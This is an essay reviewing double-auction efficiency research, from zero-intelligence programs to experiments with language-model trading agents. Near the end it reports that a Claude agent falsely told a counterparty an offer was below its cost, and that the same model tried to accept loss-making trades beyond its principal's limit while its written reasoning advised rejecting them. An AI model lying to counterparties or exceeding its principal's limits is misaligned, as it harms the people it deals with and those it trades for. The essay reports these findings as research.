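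Mistakes still happen, but the likely ones are cheap. Suppose a single unit goes to the highest bidder. One buyer values it at $1 and a large crowd of others value it at β dollars, where β is less than 1. Everyone bids at random up to their value, so somebody in the crowd will bid very nearly β. The right buyer loses whenever their own bid is below β, which happens with probability β, and each such mistake wastes 1 − β:

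Expected loss = β × (1 − β)

If the crowd values the unit at 90 cents, the wrong buyer wins 90% of the time, but each mistake wastes only 10 cents. If the crowd values it at 10 cents, each mistake wastes 90 cents but happens only 10% of the time. The expected loss is 9 cents in both cases. It peaks at 25 cents when the crowd values the unit at 50 cents (β = 0.5), so efficiency can't fall below 75%, however large the crowd.

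According to Sunder, letting sellers quote prices too raises this minimum to 81%, because a wrong trade now requires both the right buyer's bid and the seller's ask to be below the crowd's best bid. These are worst cases with an unlimited number of unsuitable traders. The loss is smaller with fewer of them, which is how a market of 12 can reach 99%.

The result also depends on the market's particular rules, including one that few people had noticed. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicates the 1993 experiment and traces its high efficiency to the rule that every trade cancels all outstanding orders, after which everyone draws a new price. A program that has drawn a price with no chance of trading therefore soon gets another try. Stock exchanges don't clear their order books after each trade, but this doesn't necessarily lower efficiency.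 Ladley describes work by Bollerslev and Domowitz in which random traders did better when the market stored more of their orders, with steadier prices and quicker trades. Ladley also notes that efficiency drops when such programs trade in several linked markets.

### Wrong prices and wrong allocations

In *Zero is Not Enough*, Cliff and Bruten (1997) called Gode and Sunder's results artefacts of the experimental set-up, objecting that the random programs had found the equilibrium price only because of the supply and demand curves they were given. When the curves are asymmetric, the average price can be far from equilibrium, and a probability calculation predicts how far.

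This is a strong objection to the claim about prices, but it bears less clearly on allocative efficiency. De Luca, Szostek and colleagues (2011), in *Studies of Interactions Between Human Traders and Algorithmic Trading Systems*, a review for the British government that Cliff co-wrote, infer that random traders in such markets would also have scored badly on efficiency. But one of the cases they give, flat supply and demand curves with more buyers than sellers, is a counterexample. Suppose five sellers each have a cost of $1 and ten buyers each value a unit at $3. Competition between the buyers should push the price up to $3. Random programs will trade at prices scattered between $1 and $3, so the average price is too low. But all five units still go to buyers who value them at $3, so efficiency is 100%. The sellers get less of the $10 surplus than they would at equilibrium.

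When supply and demand curves slope, bad prices can accompany bad allocations, because a price that is too low lets in buyers who would have been priced out at equilibrium. The size of the resulting loss depends on which traders displace which others, and cannot be calculated from the average price alone.

Cliff and Bruten's remedy was a slightly cleverer program called "zero-intelligence-plus", or ZIP. A ZIP trader adds a profit margin to its limit, so a seller with a cost of $2.00 and a margin of 10% asks $2.20. It raises the margin when others trade at better prices than its own, and lowers it when the margin is too high to attract a deal. Markets of ZIP traders produced prices much closer to the human data than markets of random programs did. ZIP traders are still very simple, so the dispute is over whether a market needs traders with a little intelligence or none at all.

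### People and programs in the same market

All of these markets contained only people or only programs. Das, Hanson and colleagues (2001), in *Agent-Human Interactions in the Continuous Double Auction*, were the first to mix them. The IBM researchers ran six experiments, each with equal numbers of people and programs. Two used ZIP. The other four used a version of the Gjerstad-Dickhaut algorithm, which estimates from recent orders how likely each price is to be accepted and picks the one with the highest expected profit. The programs waited between actions so that people could compete, for about one second in five of the experiments and five seconds in the sixth.

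De Luca, Szostek and colleagues reported that the programs earned 102.6% of what they would have earned if every trade had happened at the equilibrium price, while the people earned 87.6%. A group can exceed 100% only at the other group's expense. Together, these figures imply that the market as a whole realised roughly 95% of the surplus. Prices stayed far from equilibrium, which surprised Das and colleagues because all-human and all-program markets had both converged.

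Nobody published a replication for a decade. *Agent-Human Interactions in the Continuous Double Auction, Redux* (De Luca and Cliff, 2011) then reported four sessions, each with six people and six programs. Each person had the same price limits as one of the programs, and the limits changed every two rounds. Two sessions used ZIP and two used GDX, a later version of the Gjerstad-Dickhaut algorithm that also compares the profit from trading now with the profit from waiting. The table gives each group's earnings as a share of what it would have earned at equilibrium prices.

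| Program | Programs' earnings | People's earnings | Market efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZIP | 101.0% | 96.5% | 98.7% |
| ZIP | 103.7% | 93.1% | 98.4% |
| GDX | 105.5% | 78.9% | 92.3% |
| GDX | 107.4% | 80.9% | 94.3% |

GDX earned more for its side than ZIP did, and the market was less efficient with GDX. In the first GDX session, the people fell 21 percentage points short of their equilibrium earnings while the programs gained between 5 and 6, so about three quarters of the people's loss was surplus that nobody got. The size of the difference between the two programs is uncertain because each was tested in only two sessions, with participants who had never traded professionally.

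Some of the programs' advantage probably came from speed. In further experiments, De Luca, Szostek and colleagues released orders to the traders gradually instead of all at once, and the programs were no longer clearly superior. People's expectations may also matter. The same review describes 18 sessions run by Jens Grossklags and Carsten Schmidt, who added programs with a simple arbitrage strategy to markets of human traders. The mixed markets were more efficient than markets with only people when the people knew about the programs, and less efficient when they didn't.

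### Contests between programs

Computer scientists have spent much of the time since then looking for the most profitable trading program. By 2011 the leading strategy was Adaptive-Aggressive (AA), which beat the other programs and dominated human traders in De Luca and Cliff's *Human-Agent Auction Interactions*. The accepted ranking, from best to worst, was AA, GDX, ZIP and constrained random bidding.

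That ranking came largely from simulators in which the market stood still while a program worked out its next order. Rollins and Cliff let the programs run in parallel instead, so the market could move before a slow program's order arrived. ZIP then ranked first, followed by AA, a program that bids at random, and finally the sophisticated GDX. Earlier simulations had already suggested that the original ranking was fragile, because AA's lead depended on which other programs were in the market and in what proportions.

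These contests ranked programs only by profit, but Rust, Miller and Palmer also reported efficiency for older tournaments in *Behavior of Trading Automata in a Computerized Double Auction Market*. The tournaments were held from 1990 at the Santa Fe Institute, among programs submitted by different researchers. Markets that mixed these programs were nearly 100% efficient, and a simple rule of thumb beat programs that used statistical forecasting and learning.

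The winner, Kaplan's Sniper, makes no offers while others are haggling. It waits until the spread is small, the best offer beats the previous period's prices, or time is nearly up, and then takes the deal if the profit is large enough. This works well while other traders are posting prices. If every trader is a sniper, no one trades until a rush just before the close, and De Luca, Szostek and colleagues note that prices then never reach equilibrium. The most profitable program in a mixed market can therefore be one that would stop the market from working if everyone used it.

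The people a program trades for also have reasons to abandon random bidding. In *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, Wright and Wellman used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, to search for strategies that would earn a trader more in a market of zero-intelligence traders, and they found some. Programs that use such strategies may not trade as readily as the ones they replace.

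A random buyer with a limit of $3.25 has a 23% chance of accepting an ask of $2.50 on each turn, so it takes about four turns on average. It never waits for a better price. An agent that starts at $1.50 and raises its bid by a cent at a time needs 100 increases to reach the same ask if the seller doesn't move, and the market may close first. Gode and Sunder's 99% efficiency is good evidence that a double auction can be efficient without clever traders, but their programs kept making offers that could trade. That result is little evidence that the auction stays efficient when agents hold out for a better price, and Struski and colleagues found language models reluctant to cross the spread.

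## Language models in the classic double-auction experiment

Struski and colleagues reran Smith's 22-trader market with language models in place of students. They kept the same price limits, so the traders together could still gain at most $7.50 in a round, and equilibrium was still six trades at $2.00. Every trader in a market was a copy of the same model, either GPT-5.4, the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model traded in ten runs of five rounds. Prices never settled as close to $2.00 as the students' did, and the two larger models left much of the possible gain unrealised.

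### Rules and results

Smith's students could shout a price whenever they liked, but the models took turns. On each turn, the software randomly picked one agent that had not yet traded in that round and asked whether it wanted to quote a price. Suppose the highest standing bid was $1.80 and the lowest standing ask was $2.20. A buyer that bid $2.20 or more bought at $2.20, and both traders sat out the rest of the round. A bid between $1.80 and $2.20 became the new highest bid, and a bid of $1.80 or less had no effect. The rules for sellers mirrored these. A round lasted at most 300 turns.

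Agents saw their own limit, the best bid and ask, and a record of the orders since the start of the run. Their instructions were to maximise profit and never trade beyond their limit. The instructions didn't explain how to weigh a better price against the risk of not trading. They mentioned a cap on orders per round, but not its size.

The table gives averages over the ten runs. The fifth column shows the number of trades as a share of the six at equilibrium, and alpha is Smith's measure of how far prices deviate from $2.00.

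| Model | Round | Trades | Mean price | Share of six trades | Efficiency | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 2.6 | $2.00 | 43% | 47% | 20.1 |
| | 2 | 3.8 | $1.87 | 63% | 59% | 22.1 |
| | 3 | 3.0 | $1.96 | 50% | 56% | 18.6 |
| | 4 | 2.2 | $2.13 | 37% | 36% | 18.8 |
| | 5 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 58% | 67% | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 5.4 | $1.94 | 90% | 83% | 24.7 |
| | 2 | 4.6 | $2.26 | 77% | 70% | 20.6 |
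| | 3 | 3.9 | $2.18 | 65% | 66% | 25.7 |
| | 4 | 3.3 | $2.26 | 55% | 58% | 20.9 |
| | 5 | 4.1 | $2.24 | 68% | 72% | 28.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1 | 5.5 | $2.33 | 92% | 79% | 27.6 |
| | 2 | 5.7 | $2.29 | 95% | 86% | 18.2 |
| | 3 | 5.7 | $2.20 | 95% | 89% | 12.6 |
| | 4 | 5.8 | $2.19 | 97% | 89% | 13.6 |
| | 5 | 6.2 | $2.13 | 103% | 91% | 11.7 |

Only GPT-5.4 mini behaved at all like Smith's students, with prices moving toward equilibrium and efficiency rising. By the fifth round, its prices were typically about 23 cents away from the $2.00 equilibrium, compared with 31 cents for GPT-5.4, 56 cents for Gemini and 7 cents for the students.

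How close prices were to equilibrium was again a poor indicator of efficiency. GPT-5.4's prices were closer to equilibrium than Gemini's in four of the five rounds, but GPT-5.4's market was less efficient in all five.

For the two larger models, efficiency was close to the share of the six trades that took place. Suppose a market stops early, after a random selection of the six buyers and six sellers who should trade have made deals. Those buyers' limits average about $2.63 and those sellers' limits about $1.38, so each trade adds $1.25 on average, a sixth of the total surplus. Stopping after three trades would then realise about half the surplus. GPT-5.4 and Gemini came within nine percentage points of this prediction in all ten rounds. The results suggest that roughly the right agents traded but too few of them did, though averages can hide other patterns.

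GPT-5.4 averaged 3.0 trades and 56% efficiency in the third round. Three trades would have produced 80% efficiency if the buyers who valued the good most had traded with the sellers who had the lowest costs.

GPT-5.4 mini agents made about as many trades as they should have, but their efficiency was 6 to 13 percentage points lower than the share of expected trades they completed. Most of the lost efficiency probably came from the wrong agents trading.

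### One cent at a time

Most orders that improved on the best price did so by one cent. An improvement that small puts an agent at the front of the queue and preserves nearly all its potential profit. But a rival can beat its price a turn later, and the round may end before anyone trades.

The models differed mainly in how large a spread they would cross. Gemini agents accepted the other side's price at an average spread of about 50 cents. GPT-5.4 agents almost always waited until the spread was close to zero. GPT-5.4 mini buyers crossed spreads of about 25 cents on average, while sellers mostly waited for the spread to close.

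One-cent steps also remove the advantage that the traders with the most to gain have when bids are random. If every buyer raises the bid by one cent at a time, a buyer with a limit of $3.25 has no better chance of trading than one with a limit of $2.25 until the bid passes $2.25.

The first offer in a run strongly affected the other side of the market. Once one side of a GPT-5.4 market had opened, nearly all the first orders from the other side were exactly at the agent's own limit, which gave away all of its potential profit. Struski and colleagues attribute GPT-5.4's low trading volume to aggressive profit-seeking, but these opening orders don't fit that explanation well. An agent that wanted the best price could have opened with an ambitious offer and revised it later. GPT-5.4 mini partly reversed the pattern, with the first side sometimes opening at its limit and the second trying to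 make a profit.

Opening at the limit can also stall the market, because the exchange accepts only orders that improve on the best price. Suppose a buyer opens at $1.00, and a seller with a cost of $1.25 responds with an ask of $1.25. Only the two sellers with costs of $0.75 and $1.00 can ask less. The other nine can do nothing until someone buys at $1.25. Most of the buyers would profit by buying immediately, but if they raise the bid one cent at a time, the trade takes 25 more bids.

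GPT-5.4 mini's buyers and sellers behaved differently, although the market gave neither side an advantage. More than 90% of its sellers' improvements were one cent, while nearly 40% of its buyers' were more than 25 cents. Sellers posted about three times as many orders as buyers, and a smaller fraction of the sellers' orders led to trades. Prices were above equilibrium in every round, as expected when buyers make the larger concessions. In the first round, buyers paid about $1.80 more in total than they would have at $2.00.

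By contrast, *Competitive market behavior* (Ikica et al., 2023) found that prices in human double auctions usually start below equilibrium because buyers initially bargain harder than sellers.

### Profit per trade and completing a trade

An agent that holds out for a better price may end up with no trade. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the other agents do. Suppose a buyer values the good at v and faces an ask of a. If the buyer waits, it has a probability q of trading later at a better price p. It should accept now if

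v − a > q × (v − p)

In GPT-5.4's markets, about half the trades that should have happened did, so this example sets q at 0.5, with an ask of $2.40 and a better price of $2.00. A buyer with a limit of $3.25 should accept the ask, because it earns 85 cents by accepting and an average of about 63 cents by waiting. A buyer with a limit of $2.50 should wait, because it earns 10 cents by accepting and an average of 25 cents by waiting. At a limit of $2.80, accepting and waiting earn the same on average.

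If q were 0.95, roughly its value in GPT-5.4 mini's markets, no buyer in this experiment should accept $2.40. Waiting is therefore most profitable in a market where trades reliably go through, but if everyone waits, trades may stop going through. An agent that holds out can be serving its principal sensibly and still contribute to the loss of surplus.

This calculation is rough because q also depends on the trader's limit and the time left in the round. Asikis and Nax (2026), in *An 'Inverse' Experimental Framework to Estimate Market Efficiency*, point out that economists have no established model of optimal strategy in the continuous double auction. But GPT-5.4 almost never crossed a spread, which is hard to defend for those of its traders who had the most to lose from missing a trade.

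Language models sometimes accept less profit to make sure they complete a trade. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (2026) describes simulated electricity auctions in which buyers who failed to trade had to pay a utility 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. Language-model sellers, who could see past clearing prices, kept raising their asks, and the buyers kept accepting smaller gains rather than miss the trade. The surplus moved from buyers to sellers and was not lost.

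### Urgency and the decision to trade

Gemini was the only one of the three models whose reasoning Struski and colleagues could read. They compared what it wrote before one-cent improvements with what it wrote before crossing the spread, and ranked words by how strongly they were associated with one or the other, using a statistical correction to keep rare words from dominating. Words such as "immediate", "waiting", "secure" and "guarantee" were associated with crossing, and words such as "strategic", "room", "maximize" and "increment" with one-cent improvements. They interpret this as a shift in the agents' priorities from profit to completing the trade.

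The evidence for that interpretation is fairly weak. An agent about to trade will naturally write about executing a trade, whatever led it to do so. The researchers also built their word categories from the terms that differed most between the two kinds of decision, so the categories were bound to differ. They acknowledge that the analysis can't show what causes an agent to switch, and that written reasoning may not reflect the computation behind a decision. The analysis also doesn't explain why GPT-5.4 was much more reluctant to cross.

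Experiments that change what agents know about time are more informative. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026), pairs of agents negotiated several terms of a job offer, such as salary and start date. They had four, five or six minutes, and longer messages used up more of that time. Both agents in the main experiment were GPT-5.1, in the version that ChatGPT used at the time.

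When the agents learned only the total time at the start, they reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations (4%). When each message also included the number of seconds left, they reached a deal in 97 of 300 (32%). The offers were about equally good, but the odds of an agent accepting one were over six times as high when the agents saw the seconds left. When the agents had a known limit of five to nine turns instead of a clock, they reached a deal 98% to 100% of the time.

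Agents closed deals even more often when they were reminded on every turn that the deadline was approaching and that they should act with urgency, although the reminder didn't include how much time was left. This supports the idea that urgency makes agents close deals, which word counts alone could not establish. The other variations had less consistent results. Telling agents to track the time themselves raised GPT-5.1's deal rate from 2% to 36% but slightly lowered GPT-5 mini's.

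Sehgal and colleagues studied negotiations between two agents, without competing buyers or sellers, and had no human participants for comparison. Still, the agents in the double auction were in a similar position to the agents that did badly in those negotiations, because they knew the round would end but had no countdown. The order history included turn numbers, so from the second round onwards they could have estimated when trading would stop. GPT-5.4's results show no sign that it did, since its fourth round was its worst.

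### The turn limit

The cap of 300 turns may account for much of the lost surplus. It allows 50 turns for each of the six equilibrium trades, but many of those turns are useless because the software can pick agents who can't improve on the current prices. For example, when the best bid is $1.75 and the best ask is $2.25, six buyers and six sellers can improve on these prices, and the other ten agents can't.

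A larger share of turns is wasted as the round goes on, because the agents who can trade leave and the others stay. After five trades between the right agents, 12 agents remain, and only one buyer and one seller can still make a better offer, so only one turn in six is useful. If these two close the 50-cent gap one cent at a time, they need about 300 turns for this trade alone. They may not even do that, since neither has a rival left to compete with.

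Smith, by contrast, let trading continue within the time available until bids and offers no longer led to deals, then called once or twice for final offers before closing the market. His students could wait for the spread to close without losing the trade. The graduate class that produced his tightest prices accepted nothing until bids and offers were very close to equilibrium, and still made 9 to 11 trades in each period, compared with the equilibrium number of 10.

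Struski and colleagues concede that a higher cap might have produced more trades, but argue that slow convergence is itself a problem because a market allocates goods less efficiently and has less trustworthy prices until it reaches equilibrium.

This is a fair reply where delay does harm, as in a market for electricity that people need within the hour. It is a weaker defence of the efficiency figures, in which a trade that would have happened on turn 310 counts the same as one that would never happen. A turn also has no natural length, so 300 turns would be a very short trading day if software can process thousands of orders a second.

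The cap can't be the whole explanation, though, because all three models faced the same one. GPT-5.4 mini usually completed about six trades within it. Gemini averaged 5.4 trades in the first round and 3.3 in the fourth, so its agents must have become less willing to trade, perhaps because they were holding out for prices they had seen earlier. Prices in the GPT-5.4 and Gemini markets also didn't improve steadily from round to round.

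An earlier replication, *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior Through LLMs* (Jia and Yuan, 2024), had no such cap. It ran one session of the same market with GPT-4 agents. Agents posted prices, and the experimenters matched them whenever a bid met an ask, without requiring each new order to improve on the last. When no agent wanted to change a price, the agents received a final call, and the round ended after three calls without a response.

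| Round | Trades | Mean price | Reported alpha | Students' alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | $2.04 | 4.17 | 11.8 |
| 2 | 5 | $2.20 | 20.00 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 6 | $2.11 | 11.33 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 6 | $2.12 | 11.83 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 6 | $2.02 | 2.67 | 3.5 |

Jia and Yuan concluded that language models can't reach market equilibrium because they don't adapt from one round to the next. A single session is little evidence for such a broad claim, and GPT-4 did better than the claim suggests. It made six trades per round in four of the five rounds, and its reported alpha, which measures how far prices stray from equilibrium, was lower than the students' in the first and last rounds. Prices swung in the rounds between, whereas the students improved fairly steadily.

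The reported alphas may not be on the same scale as the students'. Smith's alpha is a standard deviation expressed as a percentage of the equilibrium price, but all five reported figures look like the average difference from $2.00 in cents. Converting them to percentages of $2.00 would halve them, and using a standard deviation would usually raise them, but rarely enough to double them. If the figures are averages in cents, they are probably too high, and GPT-4's prices were probably closer to equilibrium than the table suggests. Jia and Yuan didn't report which agents traded, so their market's efficiency is unknown.

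Still, a much older model regularly completed six trades when the round stayed open until no agent chose to act. The model, the matching rule and the final calls all differed from the later experiment, so this doesn't establish that the cap caused the difference. Rerunning GPT-5.4 with 3,000 turns, or with a countdown, would test this directly. Struski and colleagues suggest varying the length of trading, and what agents know about it, as a next step.

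### The comparison with people

The evidence that people trade more efficiently than these models is weaker than it seems. Struski and colleagues give no efficiency figures for Smith's students. Smith's counts of who traded imply efficiencies of 93% and 100% in the last two periods, but only a range of 67% to 100% in the first three. GPT-5.4 mini's efficiencies in those first three periods, 79%, 86% and 89%, all fall within that range. It was only four percentage points behind the students in the fourth period and nine behind in the fifth.

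Those gaps are between an average of ten runs and the result of a single class. Some of GPT-5.4 mini's runs may have done better than the students in the fourth round, and another class might have done worse. The students' lead over GPT-5.4 and Gemini in the last two rounds is much larger, at 28 to 57 points, and is unlikely to be luck. On prices, the students did better than all three models in every round.

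The benchmark's age is a smaller problem. Ikica and colleagues ran 104 computerised markets with more than 1,700 people and found that prices converged after a few trading periods. Asikis and Nax describe these markets as having up to ten buyers and ten sellers, who usually traded for ten rounds without knowing how many others there were. Some participants couldn't see anyone else's bids, asks or prices, while others saw the whole order book. *Evidence of general economic principles of bargaining and trade* also found prices and quantities close to equilibrium in data from 2,000 classroom experiments.

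The difference in instructions is a bigger obstacle to a fair comparison. Smith told his students that trading at their limit was better than not trading at all. The models were told to buy or sell at the best possible price and to maximise profit, and by that standard a trade at the limit is worth no more than no trade. When Smith's own sellers refused to sell at no profit, paying them five cents per deal changed their behaviour. Giving the models his original instructions, or a small reward for each trade, would show how much of their reluctance comes from the wording of the task.

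The models' failure to converge also complicates research on collusion, such as *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), because prices above equilibrium may not mean that agents are colluding.

### Model size and market rules

The smallest model produced the most efficient market, but the experiment wasn't designed to test the effect of size. It included only one pair of models from the same family, and those two models may differ in more than size.

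*Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) found the opposite order in another continuous double auction, where GPT-5 reached 89% efficiency and GPT-5 mini 80%. The market had four buyers, with values of 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers, with costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. In equilibrium, three trades would take place at a price between 65 and 70, producing a surplus of 120. Each agent acted only once per period, in random order, and could accept a standing offer, post its own or pass.

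That rule makes one-cent bargaining impossible, which may be why the larger model came out ahead. But it also means an agent that asks too much gets no second chance. If all the agents who should trade had been willing to deal at 67, all three trades would have happened whatever order the agents arrived in. So the agents' decisions, rather than a shortage of turns, caused the missing surplus.

In the timed negotiations, the smaller model again did better. GPT-5 mini closed 27% of deals when it could see the time remaining, while GPT-5 closed only 3%. Sehgal and colleagues attribute GPT-5's low rate largely to its long reasoning, which left time for only two or three messages per negotiation. These results aren't evidence of a general effect of model size. A larger model may choose better prices but still lose trades if it takes too long to agree.

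Chupilkin also kept the agents, values and costs the same and changed only the market's rules. The table gives efficiency for ten markets of five periods each, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the other two models.

| Rules | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot double auction | 98% | 92% | 64% | 100% | 89% |
| Continuous double auction | 89% | 80% | 81% | 35% | 72% |
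| Sellers post prices, buyers choose | 75% | 68% | 55% | 68% | 67% |
| Buyers post prices, sellers choose | 86% | 68% | 51% | 60% | 66% |
| Random pairs, one proposal each | 57% | 54% | 33% | 81% | 56% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash realised all the surplus in the one-shot auction but only about a third of it in the continuous one, so testing it under one set of rules would have given a misleading picture of its performance. In the one-shot auction, agents only name a price, and the exchange decides who trades. In the continuous auction, they must also decide whether to accept an offer or post their own, and they bid further below their values or asked further above their costs.

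The posted-price markets also divided the surplus very unevenly, with most of it going to the side that didn't set prices. Buyers got 84% of the surplus when sellers posted prices, and 14% when they posted prices themselves. Smith saw a milder version of this with people. When only sellers could quote prices in his experiment, competition between them soon pushed prices below equilibrium.

Chupilkin had no human participants, used a single set of values and costs, and counted a reply as a pass if his software couldn't interpret it. His results are still a reason to try one-shot clearing where agents are reluctant to cross the spread, but it wouldn't suit every model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 18 points less efficient in the one-shot auction than in the continuous one.

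## How knowing other traders' values affects efficiency

Smith's students knew only their own cards and still reached equilibrium. Smith later named the Hayek hypothesis after the economist Friedrich Hayek. As Albrecht explains it, the hypothesis is that traders can realise the gains from trade even when information is scattered among them and nobody directs the market.

People therefore don't need to know each other's values to trade efficiently, but AI agents could easily share them. People have to tell their agents what prices they will accept, as participants did in Anthropic's *Project Deal*, where Claude agents struck 186 deals. A platform could pass those limits on to the other side. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the outcome by varying what agents knew about each other while keeping the rules and instructions the same. They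 used ten language models, mostly in markets where every trader was a copy of the same model.

### A sealed auction with six traders

In the auction, three buyers and three sellers each submit one sealed price. The exchange ranks and matches the prices as in other one-shot double auctions, but each pair trades at the midpoint of its own two prices instead of at one common price. Traders who shade their prices (buyers bidding below their value, sellers asking above their cost) therefore always get a better price if the same pair still trades.

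The agents had one of three levels of information:

- **Own value only:** each agent knew its own value or cost, and who the buyers and sellers were.
- **Rankings:** agents also knew the order of the buyers by value and of the sellers by cost. The two rankings were separate, so they didn't show whether any buyer valued the good above any seller's cost.
- **Exact values:** agents knew every value and cost.

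Erdogan and colleagues drew values and costs at random between 0 and 100 and selected 30 markets. Ten had one worthwhile trade, ten had two and ten had three. The researchers also varied the gain from the least valuable of these trades, which was 2 to 8 in narrow-margin markets, 12 to 24 in medium ones and 35 to 50 in wide ones.

The table shows efficiency for five of the models.

| Model | Rankings | Exact values |
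|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

Nine of the ten models did worse when they knew other traders' exact values, and the tenth, Gemini 3.7 Flash, did better. Erdogan and colleagues chart the results for agents that knew only their own value but don't give the numbers.

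### The right pairs at incompatible prices

Erdogan and colleagues compare two measures to find out where surplus was lost. The first, realised performance, equals allocative efficiency in the auction. The second, candidate quality, is what efficiency would have been if every profitable pair that the exchange formed had traded, even where the bid was below the ask. The difference between them is the realisation gap.

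Suppose a buyer values a good at 90 but bids 50, and a seller has a cost of 30 but asks 70. The exchange pairs them, and a trade would create a surplus of 60, so candidate quality is 100%. But the bid is below the ask, so they don't trade, and realised performance is zero. If both had named a price of 60, each would have gained 30.

Candidate quality was above 99% for every model, with rankings and with exact values, so the losses came mostly from pairs that should have traded and didn't. However, candidate quality can reveal bad pairings in only 20 of the 30 markets. In the other ten, which have three worthwhile trades, every buyer values the good above every seller's cost, so any way of pairing the traders scores 100%.

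The submitted prices confirm the explanation. When agents knew other traders' exact values, sellers set asking prices further above their costs in all ten models, and buyers bid further below their own values in nine.

### Why large gains disappeared

In theory, knowing each other's exact values should make it easier for traders to trade efficiently, because the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem applies only when values are private. If a buyer who values a good at 90 and a seller who values it at 30 know each other's values, any price between 30 and 90 is an equilibrium. For example, if the seller asks 70, the buyer does best to bid 70 and gain 20. But there are many such prices, and the two agents have to pick compatible ones without communicating.

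A bid of 50 is still hard to justify. Suppose the buyer has no idea what the seller will do and treats every ask from 30 to 90 as equally likely. A bid of b then succeeds with probability (b − 30)/60, at an average price of (3b + 30)/4, so the buyer's expected gain is

(b − 30) × (110 − b) / 80

This is 15 for a bid of 50 and peaks at 20 for a bid of 70. By the same reasoning, the seller should ask 50. They would then trade at 60 and split the surplus equally. A bid of 50 makes sense only if the buyer has some reason to think the seller will give way.

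Strategic bidding loses much less of the gains from trade when values are private than when agents know each other's values. In Chatterjee and Samuelson's equilibrium, where values are private, only the trades with the smallest gains fail. When agents know the total gain from a trade, each can demand a share of it, and if both demand two thirds, the trade fails whether the gain is 6 or 60.

The auction results fit this account. In wide-margin markets, showing agents the other traders' exact values reduced the number of trades for nine models and left it unchanged for Claude Sonnet 5. In narrow-margin markets, several models, including GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, completed more trades with exact values, probably because the agents could see how little room they had to shade. If a buyer values the good at 52 and the seller's cost is 48, shading by 5 on each side prevents the trade, but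 agents that know both numbers can see that they should name a price near 50.

People seem to cope better with this information. Kimbrough and Smyth (2018), in *Testing the Boundaries of the Double Auction*, found that prices in human markets still converged when traders knew everyone's values and costs. Prices did not converge when traders had market power, meaning they could move the price by holding out. Erdogan and colleagues' agents had a lot of market power in the markets where all six traders should trade, because no spare buyer or seller could replace one that held out. Knowing exact values might therefore reduce efficiency less in larger markets.

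The agents also had only one attempt, and all the models ran at a low reasoning setting. Smith's students corrected their mistakes from one period to the next. With a second attempt, an agent that asked 70 and sold nothing might have asked 60.

Erdogan and colleagues also ran auctions with one model as the buyers and another as the sellers. In all six pairings of four models, efficiency was 5 to 15 percentage points lower when the agents knew other traders' exact values. This included the pairings with Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had done better with exact values when it traded with copies of itself.

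When only one side knew the exact values, that side got a larger share of the gains in all four models tested this way. A principal may therefore want its agent to have information that makes the market less efficient when both sides have it.

### Bargaining with a chance to reply

Knowing exact values had a different effect when agents could respond to each other's offers. In a second experiment, one buyer and one seller bargained over a single good, with a limit of two, four or six messages. At the intermediate level of information, the agents were told that a mutually profitable price existed.

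In bargaining with four messages, knowing the other trader's exact value raised GPT-5.1's agreement rate from 70% to 93%. With six messages, it raised Grok 4.7's rate from 80% to 100%. Any agreement realises the full surplus from that trade, so Grok 4.7's bargaining became fully efficient.

Erdogan and colleagues nevertheless count both results as a decline, because they score bargaining by how evenly the agents share the surplus. For a buyer's value v, a seller's cost c and a price p, the score is

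4 × (v − p) × (p − c) / (v − c)²

An equal split of the surplus scores 1 and a failure to agree scores 0. If the buyer's value is 90 and the seller's cost is 30, a price of 60 scores 1 and a price of 33 scores 0.19. Grok 4.7's agents stopped losing surplus, but one side now got nearly all of it, so the average score among agreements fell from 0.89 to 0.17.

The agent that moved first usually got most of the surplus. With two messages, the first agent makes the only offer and the second can only accept or reject it. GPT-5.1 sellers with exact values got 97.3% of the surplus when they made that offer and 0.4% when the buyer did. Most models split the surplus more evenly in longer conversations, but Grok 4.7 sellers still got 98.7% when they went first with six messages.

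Knowing exact values probably helped here and hurt in the auction because traders here could reply to offers. If a seller asks 85 for something the buyer values at 90, the buyer can accept and still gain 5, so the high price only shifts surplus to the seller. In the sealed auction, the buyer may already have bid 50, in which case the same ask prevents the trade and the surplus is lost.

Bluffing is also harder when traders know each other's exact values. In one negotiation where agents knew only their own values, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 22.4 falsely told a GPT-5.1 buyer that an offer of 25 was below that cost. The buyer, which valued the good at 26.6, took the claim seriously in its private notes. The seller later rejected a final offer of 26, which would have given it a profit of 3.6, and the two lost the surplus of 4.2 that a trade would have produced.

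Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a loss-making price in 8.9% of negotiations when it was given only its own value, in 5.6% when it was also told that a profitable price existed, and never when it was given exact values. In its written explanations for 11 of these 13 attempts, the model recommended rejecting the offer. The software blocked all 13 deals, but a real platform might not have access to the principal's limit.

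Private information doesn't always prevent agreement. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had language models negotiate supply contracts in which only the buyer had information about demand. Of the 9,840 negotiations, 98.9% ended in a deal. These contracts set a quantity as well as a payment, so the agents could have reached a deal nearly every time without realising most of the surplus.

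### Barter with two goods and with ten

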